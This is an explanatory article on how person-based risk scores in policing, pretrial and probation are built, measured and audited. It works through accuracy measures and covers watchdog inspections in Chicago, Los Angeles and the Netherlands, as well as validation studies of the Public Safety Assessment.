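# Audits of Person-Based Risk Scores and the Validation of High-Stakes AI Predictions

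## What a risk score for a person is, and what it means to validate one

A person-based risk score is a number or tier that estimates how likely a named individual is to have a given outcome within a set time. Police forces, courts and probation services use such scores to rank people by the chance that they will be shot, commit a crime or miss a court date. Some scores come from a points table that a clerk could fill in by hand, and others come from machine-learning models with more than a thousand inputs. A score can affect whether someone waits for trial in jail or gets a visit from a police officer or social worker. For that reason, outsiders have audited a number of these scores. An audit here is any check by someone other than the score's developer or user.

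The scores fall into a few types. Police lists name the people a department thinks are most likely to shoot someone or be shot; Chicago began producing one in 2012. Pretrial risk tools score people after an arrest, and judges consult the scores when deciding whether to release them before trial. Probation and parole scores help officers decide how closely to supervise someone after a conviction. Place-based prediction forecasts where and when crime will occur and does not name anyone. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a think-tank review from July 2026, notes that the RAND Corporation's 2013 guide to the field also included working out who committed a past crime, which is hardly a forecast. That use matters because a list of likely future victims can end up being used as a list of suspects.

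### How developers build a score

Every score is built from past records of people whose outcomes are known. One example is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial tool that Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use statewide. According to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a page from APPR, the organisation that trains courts to use the tool, researchers analysed about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions to find which facts best predicted three outcomes during pretrial release: failure to appear (missing a required court date), a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent crime. They chose nine, covering age, the current charge, criminal history and past court attendance. Each fact adds points according to how strongly it is associated with the outcome. The points for failure to appear and for new arrest convert to scales of one to six, as the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's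 *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) sets out, while the points for violence determine only whether the defendant gets a warning flag. The predictions cover the pretrial period, whatever its length.

Local officials draw up a separate matrix that ties scores to conditions of release, so the same score may lead to different treatment in two counties. The judge makes the final decision in both.

Machine learning changes the number of inputs to a risk score more than it changes the method for building one. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, started with 12.7 million Chicago police records, linked those that seemed to belong to the same person, and computed 1,411 inputs for each individual. One input counts a person's arrests for armed robbery in the past two years. Another counts recent gun-possession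 arrests among people once involved in the same incident as that person. The model predicted whether a police report would record the person being shot within 18 months.

Who gets a score and what cutoff triggers action are also important choices. Heller and colleagues scored only people with at least one arrest or two reported victimisations in the previous 50 months, which excludes future victims who had little or no contact with the police in that period. The cutoff often reflects capacity. For example, an agency with enough caseworkers for 1,000 people makes a list of 1,000 names.

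### Measuring accuracy in an invented city

Suppose a police department scores 100,000 people and lists the 1,000 with the highest scores. Over the next 18 months, 500 of the 100,000 people are shot, including 50 who were on the list.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all scored people who have the outcome | 500 of 100,000, or 0.5% |
| Positive predictive value (also "precision") | Share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome | 50 of 1,000, or 5% |
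| Recall (also "sensitivity") | Share of people with the outcome whom the list flags | 50 of 500, or 10% |
| False positive rate | Share of people without the outcome whom the list flags anyway | 950 of 99,500, or about 1% |

This list does ten times better than picking names at random, but it misses 90% of the victims and is wrong about 19 of every 20 names. Its false positive rate is low, but still amounts to 950 people because so many people are never going to be shot. Plain accuracy, the share of all 100,000 people whom the department classified correctly, is misleading here because the list scores 98.6% and an empty list would score 99.5%.

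Whether 5% is good enough depends on what happens to the other 950 people. An unneeded offer of counselling does little harm, but unneeded police attention can do a lot. For this reason, Heller and colleagues propose using shooting predictions to steer social services and warn about using them to direct law enforcement.

The measures in the table all describe one cutoff, while ranking accuracy covers the whole order from highest score to lowest. It is usually called AUC, for "area under the curve", and it is the chance that a random person who had the outcome scored above a random person who did not. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Researchers report AUC constantly, but it can mislead badly when outcomes are rare. If the 450 victims missing from the list are scattered at random among the other 99,000 people, the AUC is about 0.55, barely better than guessing. If they all rank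 immediately below the cutoff, in places 1,001 to 1,450, the AUC is 0.99. The department's list contains the same 50 victims and 950 others in both cases. The high AUC is still informative, since it means that a list of 1,450 names would have included every victim, but that does not help a department with only 1,000 places. Heller and colleagues avoided both plain accuracy and AUC for reasons like this and reported results for roughly the top 1% of the ranking.

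A score is calibrated if the risks it assigns match how often the outcome occurs. For example, among people assigned a risk of 20%, about 20% should have the outcome. Software that shows "5%" beside each of the 1,000 listed names is calibrated for that group. If it showed "20%" instead, it would overstate their risk fourfold, even though the ranking, the list and the AUC would be the same. Calibration alone does not make a score useful, because software that showed "0.5%" beside all 100,000 names would be calibrated overall but would not identify who is at higher risk.

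Calibration and positive predictive value both depend on the base rate, so good results in one population may not hold in another. Suppose the scoring rule is used in a safer city, where 50 people in 100,000 will be shot instead of 500, and it still flags a tenth of the future victims and about 1% of everyone else. For every 100,000 people, it would flag 5 future victims and about 950 others, so only about one flag in 190 would be correct. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) report in *Against Predictive Optimization* that some jurisdictions adopted the PSA although their base rate of violent reoffending was less than a tenth of the rate in the tool's training data. As a result, the thresholds for detention were far off, and courts detained too many people.

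### Five questions behind the word "validated"

Courts and vendors describe risk tools as validated, and in at least one place the word has a legal definition. Under the California Legislature's *SB36* (2019), validating a pretrial tool means measuring its accuracy and reliability in assessing the risk of a missed court date or a new offence, and any disparate effect by gender, race or ethnicity. Agencies must do so at least every three years, with recent local data if they have them. The law separately requires published figures on release rates and on how often judges depart from a tool's recommendation, but a tool can count as validated without evidence that it improves judges' decisions or defendants' outcomes. APPR similarly distinguishes "validation studies" of how well the PSA predicts from "implementation studies" of how courts use it and to what effect.

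Medicine has the same problem with models that predict disease. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* calls the term "validated" ill defined and warns that people may mistake a validated model for one approved for use. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) went further and titled their article *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*. It helps to split validation into five questions, because each needs a different kind of audit.

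An inspector with a right of access to files, databases and staff can check whether the running system matches its design, but hardly anyone else can. For instance, the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that the department's scores were not updated from August 2016 until January 2019. A statistician who tested only the formula would have had no reason to notice the gap.

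By validation, most people mean checking whether the scores match the outcomes that officials later record. This match is called predictive validity, and an accuracy study measures it by collecting scores, waiting for the outcomes, and calculating the measures above. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) did this with 4,570 cases from one county in South Dakota. Outsiders can do it too if they obtain the data, as journalists did with the commercial score COMPAS.

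Heller and colleagues describe two conditions that such a study has to meet. The score may use only information that was available on the day of the prediction, and the test must use data that played no part in building the model. They point to an influential earlier model of gun violence that failed both. It relied on arrests that would not yet have been in the records when a caseworker needed the forecast, and its developers tested it on the data they had fitted it to. A model can also perform worse elsewhere than its developer reported. Epic, a health-technology company, claimed an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 study that found 0.63.

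Even a well-run accuracy study assumes that its records reflect reality, so someone also has to check whether they do. Most scores predict a proxy outcome, which is a recorded event, such as an arrest, that stands in for the event of interest, such as a crime. More records of the same kind will not reveal a mismatch between the two. Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) note in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* that a model can look accurate on re-arrest and be quite inaccurate on actual crime, because police arrest some racial groups more than others even for offences that the groups commit at similar rates.

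*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their medical costs. The algorithm seemed well calibrated for both Black and white patients when judged by costs. But Black patients had lower costs than equally sick white patients because they had worse access to care, and researchers found large disparities when they used more direct measures of health. To detect these disparities, an auditor needed a second source of outcome data that was independent of the cost data.

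Where no such source exists, a partial test may still be possible. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes naming something the score must not be predicting, such as race, and checking whether the score predicts the permitted outcome measurably better than it predicts the forbidden one. In an admissions example, the score passed this check for gender but failed it for race. A failure is inconclusive, as Coston says, but it is a good reason to examine what the model has learned.

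Records can also be missing altogether. Selective labels are outcomes that are known only for some people because an earlier decision prevented the others from being observed. A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so nobody learns whether they would have appeared if released. Similarly, a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Analysts can estimate the missing outcomes, but only by making assumptions about the people they cannot observe.

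Accurate scores and honest records do not establish whether people make better decisions when they see the score. They may ignore it. In one large pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, employment caseworkers had a tool that suggested the best programme for each jobseeker, and they largely ignored it. The cleanest audit is a randomised trial. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) reports one in which a judge received the PSA scores and a recommendation in randomly chosen cases and neither in the others. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2024) shows how to use a trial of this design to compare the human alone, the human with the algorithm, and the algorithm alone.

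The last part of validating a score is testing whether the people it singles out end up better off. This takes a field test that follows their outcomes. The test can be a randomised trial or a quasi-experiment, which compares treated and untreated people who were not assigned at random but are as alike as the researchers can make them. *Predictions Put Into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) reports a quasi-experiment on the 426 people on Chicago's pilot list. People on the list were no less likely to be shot than the comparison group, and more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

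Saunders and colleagues suspect that some officers used the list as a source of leads in unsolved shootings. If so, this is a feedback loop, in which a prediction changes what officials do and so changes the records later used to train or test it. A feedback loop can make a list look either less or more accurate than it was. Suppose that in the invented city caseworkers visit all 1,000 people on the list and prevent all 50 shootings. An accuracy study would then find that nobody on the list was shot and report a positive predictive value of zero, even though the list had led to the visits that prevented the shootings. If detectives instead search the list for suspects, and the study measures arrests for shootings, the list will look more accurate than it was.

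## Inspections by public watchdogs in Chicago, Los Angeles and the Netherlands

Inspectors general in Los Angeles and Chicago used their access to files and staff to examine police scores, and published their findings in 2019 and 2020. The Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate followed in February 2026 with an inspection of the scores that probation officers use. All three checked whether the scores in daily use matched their design, and found that they at least partly did not. None studied how accurate the scores were.

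### Chicago's list after the pilot

After the pilot list that RAND studied, researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built five more versions, and the police department received $3.8 million in federal grants for the programme. The first five versions, called the Strategic Subject List, gave each person a numerical score. The sixth, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, went live in January 2019 and put people into tiers instead. The aim was to estimate how likely someone was to become a "party to violence", meaning the shooter or the victim in a shooting, within 18 months.

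According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General, 399,412 people had a risk score by July 2018. By then, the Chicago Police Department was scoring everyone it had arrested in the four years before the calculation, including people with no history of violence and people arrested only for some kinds of speeding.

Version 5 used eight facts about each person. It counted the times they had been shot, the times they had been the victim of an aggravated assault or battery, and their arrests for weapons offences, violence and drugs. It also used their age at their latest arrest, any gang affiliation on file, and whether their involvement in crime was rising or falling. Version 6 dropped the drug arrests and the gang affiliation. Version 3 had also counted arrests made with another party to violence, but version 5 did not.

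Two of these inputs describe victims, yet the department gave no score to victims it had never arrested. Chicago police assign a permanent identification number to each person they arrest and fingerprint, and the department could not attach a score to someone without one. The model was meant to find people at risk of gunshot wounds, but it left out people who had been shot and never arrested. An accuracy study that followed only people with scores would have missed this problem, because its data would not have included those victims. Heller and colleagues later got around the lack of identification numbers by linking records.

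The freeze in the scores between August 2016 and January 2019 also looks worse because the model forecast only 18 months ahead. Forecasts made in August 2016 expired in about February 2018, but officers could still consult them for another eleven months. All the scores on file in July 2018 were therefore out of date. People with no further arrests kept their old scores, and people first arrested after August 2016 had none.

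Some of the data was also wrong. The inspectors found people with no recorded age at their latest arrest, people with crimes dated after their deaths, and people with more weapons incidents in the past four years than in the past ten. These errors affected only a small percentage of the people with scores, but a missing age could matter a lot because the model gave younger people higher scores.

On these grounds the inspector general called the scores and tiers "unreliable". A footnote explains that the word has its everyday meaning, an inadequate basis for operational use, and not its statistical one. The distinction limits the finding considerably, because the inspectors did not compare the scores with later shootings. Their evidence is equally compatible with a formula that never worked and with one that identified future victims and shooters well on the day of the calculation but whose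 scores then became outdated in the database.

The model also counted arrests regardless of their outcome, so an arrest raised a person's score even if the prosecutor dropped the case or a jury acquitted. Whether this is a flaw depends on how the score is used. Such arrests might still help predict whether someone will be shot, and the inspector general expressly took no view on whether arrest alone does so. The objection was mainly to the consequences of a high score, which could lead to a "custom notification", a programme that was supposed to connect people at risk with social services. Under the department's own order, anyone who received a notification might face harsher charges if police arrested them again, so an arrest that no court had upheld could contribute to a heavier charge later. The inspector general recommended that any future model treat arrests with and without convictions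 differently and take account of whether prosecutors brought charges.

### Who saw the Chicago scores

Every sworn officer in Chicago could look up the scores, and nobody monitored who did. From March 2015, officers also referred to the scores in the narrative part of arrest reports, so anyone who could read a report could see the score. The county sheriff had access under a data-sharing agreement from 2015, although senior technical staff told the inspectors that no outside agency did. The State's Attorney sometimes received defendants' scores with other records, and the morning email to the mayor's office about the previous day's shootings sometimes mentioned whether a victim or offender had a score. Staff at the outside agencies said they had received no guidelines on what the scores meant.

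Some officers in the department also misunderstood who had scores. The only training material for commanders dated from version 3. One district commander guessed that about 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer thought all of them were. In the department's own data for version 5, 16.3% were confirmed gang members.

This kind of misreading is probably hard to detect in any other way, because a study of the score's accuracy would give the same result however officers interpreted the score. But an officer who believes that everyone on a list belongs to a gang will take a score as an accusation. Several senior officers, including a bureau chief, told the inspectors that the models were meant only for the custom notifications. But written directives also tied the models to a scheme for prosecuting repeat offenders, in which the score was one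 of ten possible criteria, and to the department's wider strategy against gangs.

The department had contracted RAND to evaluate versions 1, 5 and 6. When RAND published its evaluation of version 1, the department announced that it was already using version 5. Neither RAND nor the department evaluated versions 2 to 5, even though an extension of the federal grant included money to test the last two models. The inspector general reported no result for version 6. A department that replaces its model faster than anyone can test it can respond to every bad result by saying that the model has changed, and in this case nobody could have known whether the change was an improvement.

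In August 2019 the department told the inspectors that it planned to end the programme. It had not received the algorithm from the university, so it could not have run the programme alone after the partnership ended. It shut the programme down on November 1, 2019, before the inspector general published the advice.

### Points in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles police used a much simpler score, which was itself loosely designed. Operation LASER (Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration) began in one police area in 2011 and had reached 16 of the city's 21 areas by the time of the inspection. Its designers compared it to laser surgery, with violent repeat offenders as the tumours. One half of the programme, the Chronic Offender Program, ranked people, and the other sent patrols to small zones with a history of gun crime.

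*Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, sets out the points analysts were supposed to assign.

| Fact about the person | Original rule | Rule from 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Gang member | 5 points | 5 points |
| On parole or probation | 5 points | 5 points |
| Guns | 5 points for any past arrest with a handgun | 5 points for each incident involving a gun in the last two years |
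| Violent crime | 5 points for any on the person's record | 5 points for each arrest in the last two years |
| "Quality police contacts" | 1 point for each in the last two years | 1 point for each in the last two years |

Each area listed its 12 highest scorers, and from 2017 kept five to ten more people in reserve. Officers received a bulletin with the person's photograph, address, vehicles and recent contacts with the police.

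The 2017 change made a large difference to scores. For example, suppose a gang member on probation was arrested once, three years ago, for robbing someone with a handgun, and has had three quality contacts since. He has 23 points under the original rule but 13 under the later one, because the robbery is too old to count. The later rule also has no maximum, so four recent arrests for armed robbery add 40 points on their own. A total in the database is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which rule the analyst applied.

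The Los Angeles points also did not represent the probability of any stated outcome within any stated period, whereas Chicago's model claimed to forecast involvement in a shooting within 18 months, which could have been checked. The written guidance in Los Angeles did not specify which crimes counted as violent, what made someone a gang member, or whether possessing a gun counted as using one. Staff told the inspectors that a "quality" contact was a street interview in which a gun had come up. Because contacts earned points, police attention could raise a person's rank and so attract more attention.

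The database listed 637 people, 234 of them marked as active, when the department suspended it in August 2018. The inspectors found that 112 of the 637, more than one in six, had zero points. Of the eight areas the inspectors visited, two did not use the points at all. Five chose people on informal referrals from officers, and three calculated points only after choosing people, because the database required them. Three areas had listed people whose only arrests were for property crime.

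A breakdown of points by category existed for only 255 of the 637 people. Among those, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime and about half had no gun-related arrest, although the programme was about violent repeat offenders. These figures may understate people's records, because the inspectors calculated the number of arrests by dividing the points by five. That is correct for anyone scored under the 2017 rule, but the rule ignored arrests more than two years old, so a person with a long but older record of violence would be counted as having none. The original rule gave five points however many violent crimes were on the record, so the method would undercount arrests for anyone scored under it. The figures do show that many of these people were not put on the list because of recent violence.

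The consequences for people on the list varied as much as the selection did. Four of the eight areas sent letters telling people that the police had identified them. Two areas did nothing further about the people on their lists, while another told its patrol officers to try to make contact with them every day. City lawyers had approved wording for the bulletins stating that being on one was not a reason to detain anybody, but one area used its bulletins to tell officers to stop the person anyway. Separate guidance from the department stated that stops should be legal "in many situations", and the inspectors wanted "many" changed to "all".

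The inspectors read all 2,250 updates in the database to find out how LASER had affected the people on its list. About a third recorded arrests, and a seventh recorded traffic or pedestrian stops. A fifth described attempts to find people or check on their probation, and in about 70% of these attempts the officers reported that they could not find the person. For about half of all the entries, the inspectors could not tell whether LASER had prompted the activity or an officer had merely copied an unrelated event into the file. Nearly 30% of the people had no entries. The inspectors concluded that the direct effect on most people on the list was probably limited, which offers some reassurance to those who feared constant harassment. However, the database cannot show that the programme achieved anything, because it does not separate the programme's work from ordinary policing.

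Even with perfect records, it would have been unclear how to measure the programme's success. The original goal was to "extract" violent offenders from a neighbourhood, so an arrest counted as a success. Later documents described letters and offers of services to deter people from crime, and an arrest would mean that this deterrence had failed. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General pointed out that the two aims need different measures of success, and supported the department's plan to abandon extraction.

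### Patrol time from parked cars

The place-based half of LASER seemed easier to measure. Most patrol cars carried a device that reported their location, and the department added up the hours that cars spent in each zone. It compared this total, which it called the "dosage", with crime in the zone. Testing whether patrols reduce crime requires a reliable measure of how much patrolling took place.

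For 2018, the department's system showed 138,498 hours in the LASER zones. The inspectors found that 51% of those hours came from cars with the status "not in service", which the department explained as empty police cars parked in the zones. It counted them deliberately, on the theory that even a parked police car deters crime, which is arguable. But three areas had each drawn a zone around a department building, so every car in its car park added to the total. Cars parked at these buildings seem to have accounted for up to about a third of the year's hours. After removing the doubtful hours, the inspectors calculated an average of 4.6 hours of police presence per zone per day, the largest share of which was officers answering calls.

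The inspectors also compared patrol time with crime, but warned against reading much into the results because they could not control for other influences on crime. Patrol time rose by 5% from 2017 to 2018, while violent crime fell by 5% in the zones and 4% outside them. This pattern did not hold in the quarterly figures. In the first quarter, patrol time was 23% higher than a year earlier and violent crime was 2% lower. In the last quarter, patrol time fell by 17% and violent crime fell by 9%. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven areas and the same or worse in six.

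PredPol, a commercial program that the department used to forecast where thefts of and from vehicles would occur in the next 12 hours, had a similar problem. Two systems tracked the time that officers spent in the predicted locations, and their records conflicted in ways that would make a forecast hard to test. For the Devonshire area, one system recorded 3,877 hours in 2018 and the other 901. For Harbor, the figures were 9 and 373. One system relied on officers to log in and out of each location by hand, which they could forget to do, and the other used location devices.

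The inspectors then looked at the location data for January 2019, which recorded 24,247 visits to predicted locations. About 74% of the visits lasted less than a minute, so most were probably cars driving past. The most-visited location, with 458 visits, contained a police building. The data also included five visits of more than ten hours, but the logs for those units showed officers answering calls elsewhere, and the inspectors never found out why the system had counted the time. Errors like these could hide a real effect of patrols, or make a quiet location appear heavily patrolled because officers parked there.

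### OxRec's formulas the wrong way round

The Dutch inspectors went further and read the source code of OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool. Three probation organisations in the Netherlands advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and offenders, and they must fill in OxRec for each person. The officer enters 13 characteristics, such as age, sex, past violence, drug misuse, income and neighbourhood. OxRec returns the probability that the person will reoffend within one year and within two years, for crime in general and for violent crime, along with a label of low, medium or high. For general reoffending, the medium band runs from 30% to 50%. Probation officers used the tool about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, and the percentage went automatically into the report on the person.

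In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms", 2026), the inspectorate reported three faults in the software, all present since the probation service began using OxRec in 2018. The programmers had swapped the formulas for people in detention and for everyone else, so the tool overestimated the risk of people outside prison and underestimated the risk of prisoners. The weight for drug problems in the general score was 0.512 instead of the published 0.571, which made the risk of drug users too low. The software also treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. This last fault happened to do no harm, because the swap made the software use the correct formula for them, the one for detainees.

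The Dutch version also left out two inputs from the original Oxford formula, which gave extra risk to people with a migration background and to people with a severe mental illness such as psychosis. It dropped migration background to avoid discriminating and mental illness for lack of data. For migration background, the developers gave every person 30.75% of the extra weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners in the original data were migrants. For mental illness, the software assumed that nobody had one, so people with psychosis got scores that were too low under the original formula. Filling in an average is reasonable for estimating the risk of a whole population, but it gives wrong answers for individuals. The developers should have refitted all the weights without the missing inputs.

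To estimate the effect of the errors, the inspectors generated all of the more than 2.9 million possible combinations of answers to OxRec's questions and scored each one twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service's software did.

| Label from the probation software | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Same as intended | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
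| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

About 21% of the combinations got the wrong label for general reoffending and about 6% for violent reoffending. For general reoffending, the scores that were too low were off by 4.9 percentage points on average and the scores that were too high by 6.2, with some errors above 15 points. The effect on violent reoffending was smaller because the two formulas that the programmers had swapped differ less for that outcome.

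These figures are shares of simulated cases, though almost everyone who has quoted them since has taken them as shares of real ones. The simulation counts each combination once, however rare it is in life, so half of the imaginary people are women and half misuse drugs. The share of actual suspects with the wrong label could be higher or lower than 21%, and finding it would take the real files. The figures also include the effect of the two omitted inputs as well as the programming mistakes. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), the justice ministry's response to the inspection, attributes the whole 21% to faults of implementation, but part of it comes from the decision to leave out migration background, which hardly anyone wants to reverse.

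In the simulation, "wrong" means that the software departed from the intended formula, but that formula was itself unreliable in the Netherlands. Its weights came from 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009, while the Dutch probation service also applied it to people who had not been convicted. The Dutch version defined 11 of the 13 inputs differently from the Swedish one. For example, it counted volunteering or caring for one's children as having a job. In a validation study of 15,401 Dutch people, the ranking accuracy (AUC) was 0.68, down from 0.75 in Sweden, and the predicted risks were much too high overall. The developers scaled down everyone's score to correct the overestimate but kept the Swedish weights.

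### How the mistake lasted seven years

Nobody noticed the swap, partly because that validation study took place before the launch and tested the formula on research data. It did not check the program that the probation service then wrote, and the service did not validate the tool again. OxRec's formula is public, so a programmer could have caught the swap by calculating the scores of a few invented people by hand and comparing them with the software's output. The inspectors found too few tests of this kind, and no single person or body responsible for the algorithms.

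Probation officers were in a poor position to catch it, because the software showed them the result without the weights behind it and they often never learn whether the people they assess go on to reoffend. Their training also discouraged them from doubting the score. A training podcast told them that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin, and suggested that, when the score disagreed with them, they might check whether it was only a point or two from the next category and adjust their opinion. In 2023 and 2024 their final judgement matched OxRec's label in 78% of cases. This doesn't show that they deferred to the tool, because officers and software used many of the same facts and would often have agreed anyway.

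The law professor Gijs van Dijck had already argued in 2020 that the neighbourhood input could introduce ethnic profiling indirectly, since some neighbourhoods have many more residents with a migration background than others. The probation service replied that ethnicity was not one of the tool's questions, and the minister at the time said that the input reflected socio-economic status. Neither reply addresses his argument that neighbourhood can act as a proxy for ethnicity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes both neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. An agency may use them only under strict conditions, one of which is to show that they substantially improve the predictions.

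The probation service had defended the neighbourhood score by saying that it moved the result by only 0 to 2% on average. If so, the score can hardly have improved the predictions much, which weakens the case for using it. The inspectors concluded that using the two inputs without meeting the conditions was unlawful. Neither they nor the probation service had measured whether OxRec gave worse results for people with a migration background. The ministry has left that question to the service's improvement programme.

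The inspectorate told the probation service about its first findings in July 2025. The service repaired the swapped formulas that autumn and stopped using OxRec on February 12, 2026, the day the inspection report came out. In written answers to parliament, *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*, State Secretary Van Bruggen (2026) defended the delay by saying that so many probation officers first needed new working arrangements. At the usual rate, officers would have run about 25,000 more assessments in those seven months, some of them after the repair. During the pause, officers use a structured questionnaire and check each other's work. The ministry intends to bring OxRec back once the improvements are complete and promised parliament a progress report in autumn 2026. Judging by news coverage, the tool was still out of use in early December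 2026.

### Tools with correct software

The inspection covered three other tools, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, which probation officers use for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Officers' judgements matched these tools' scores in 82.1% of cases, more often than they matched OxRec. The inspectors found no errors in how the software calculated the scores, but there is less evidence for these tools in the Netherlands than there is for OxRec. The probation service had no record that anyone had tested STABLE-2007 or ACUTE-2007 on Dutch offenders. A Dutch study of STATIC-99R found an AUC of 0.74, but it used data from 1995 to 2002 and did not check calibration.

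The European Union's AI Act may regulate OxRec more strictly than the three tools for sexual offences. The inspectorate considers OxRec an AI system under the Act because a statistical procedure learned its weights from data on people whose later offending was known. It would then be a high-risk system, subject to requirements on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight from August 2030. Those requirements would not cover the three tools for sexual offences, because people devised their scoring rules. The probation service disagrees that OxRec is an AI system, because the tool does not keep learning while in use.

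Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026) reject that last argument in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, a Dutch law journal article on what the Act covers, because the Act does not require a system to keep learning. They find the inspectorate's reasoning persuasive at first sight but also have doubts. OxRec uses a regression method from the 1970s in which people choose the inputs and the computer only estimates their weights. Whether someone calls that statistics or machine learning seems to depend partly on their profession.

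The Dutch inspection did not examine what happened to the people with wrong scores. The inspectors found 97 published court rulings that mention OxRec, but did not investigate how the scores had affected the probation service's advice or the judges' decisions. A member of parliament asked how many violent offenders had been released early because of the errors. Van Bruggen answered that nobody could establish this, because the advice always rested on human judgement, which cannot be reconstructed afterwards. That is true of the existing records. The software showed officers the OxRec result and immediately asked for their final judgement. Had it also asked for their judgement before showing the result, the probation service would now have more than seven years of paired answers and could at least say how often officers changed their judgement after seeing the score.

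## Accuracy studies of pretrial risk tools

The inspectors in Chicago, Los Angeles and the Netherlands examined how agencies ran their scores but did not measure accuracy. Researchers, by contrast, have put much effort into testing how well American pretrial risk tools predict, as Bechtel, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Evidence Over Imitation* (2024), but know little about how local courts use them.

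Nearly all of these studies share one design, which Access to Justice Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) describes as comparing people's risk levels with how often they went on to fail. The researcher takes people whom judges released in the past and finds the score each had after the arrest. The researcher then uses court and police records to identify who missed a court date or had a new arrest before the case closed. The study reports the ranking accuracy (AUC) and the rate of each outcome at each score.

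The choice of which defendants to include in an accuracy study can matter as much as the statistics. Cohen, Lowenkamp and Hicks, in *Revalidating the Federal Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (PTRA)* (2018), started with 222,296 federal defendants who had a score. They excluded 111,400 whom judges had not released, then 24,376 whose cases were still open and 1,151 with no assessment date. That left 85,369, so the test excluded about 62% of the people with scores.

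*Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a study of Multnomah County, Oregon, reduced 34,920 assessments to 7,077 by keeping only closed cases and only each person's first assessment. Keeping only closed cases gives every defendant a complete record, but it over-represents short cases because the study covers only two and a half years. The study also found signs that people on longer release miss court and get arrested more, so its failure rates are probably a little low.

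### From a criminal record to a score

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is the easiest tool to work through by hand because the Laura and John Arnold Foundation has published all of its point values. The PSA calculates three separate totals.

| Fact about the defendant | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or younger) |
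| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any past conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Past misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Past felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Past violent conviction | – | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
| Missed court in the past two years | 2 (4 if twice or more) | 1 (2 if twice or more) | – |
| Missed court longer ago | 1 | – | – |
| Past sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
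| Maximum | 7 | 13 | 7 |

Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for stealing a car. He has another charge pending and one misdemeanour conviction, he missed a court date last year, and he has never been sentenced to jail. On the missed-court scale, he gets one point for the pending charge, one for the conviction and two for the missed date, and the total of four converts to a score of 4 out of six. On the new-arrest scale, he gets two points for his age, three for the pending charge, one for the conviction and one for the missed date, and the total of seven converts to a 5. His violence total is two, below the four required for a warning flag.

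Small changes in the record affect these results unevenly. Without the pending charge, his new-arrest score would fall from 5 to 3, but his missed-court score would stay at 4 because three and four points both convert to that score. If the police had arrested him for assault instead of theft, with all else the same, his violence total would be four points, which would trigger the flag.

*PSA Requirements* (2022), from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), forbids staff to calculate the scores by hand, which could introduce errors, or to merge the three scores into one. It also requires the report to show the person's answer for each of the nine factors so that a defence lawyer can check the calculation.

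### One site's results, worked through

*Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, December 2025) is a University of New Mexico study of the PSA in the state, done for the state courts' administrative office. It began with 53,268 cases and kept 10,872 felony cases from two of six judicial districts. It excluded the other four because their jails' release logs were too often missing, handwritten or badly scanned. This table shows the results for new arrests, with counts calculated from the published rates.

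| New-arrest score | People | With a new arrest or charge | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,310 | 185 | 8.0% |
| 2 | 2,825 | 345 | 12.2% |
| 3 | 2,158 | 438 | 20.3% |
| 4 | 1,940 | 545 | 28.1% |
| 5 | 867 | 295 | 34.0% |
| 6 | 772 | 312 | 40.4% |
| All | 10,872 | 2,120 | 19.5% |

The rate of new arrests rose with each step in the score, and people with a 6 were five times as likely to have a new arrest as people with a 1. These results would usually count as validating the tool. However, 460 of the 772 people in the top group, about 60%, had no new arrest. The top group accounted for only 15% of the people with new arrests, less than the much larger group with a score of 4.

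If a court treated everyone who scored 4 or higher as high risk, it would flag 3,579 people, including 54% of those who were later arrested again. About two-thirds of the people flagged (2,427) were not arrested again.

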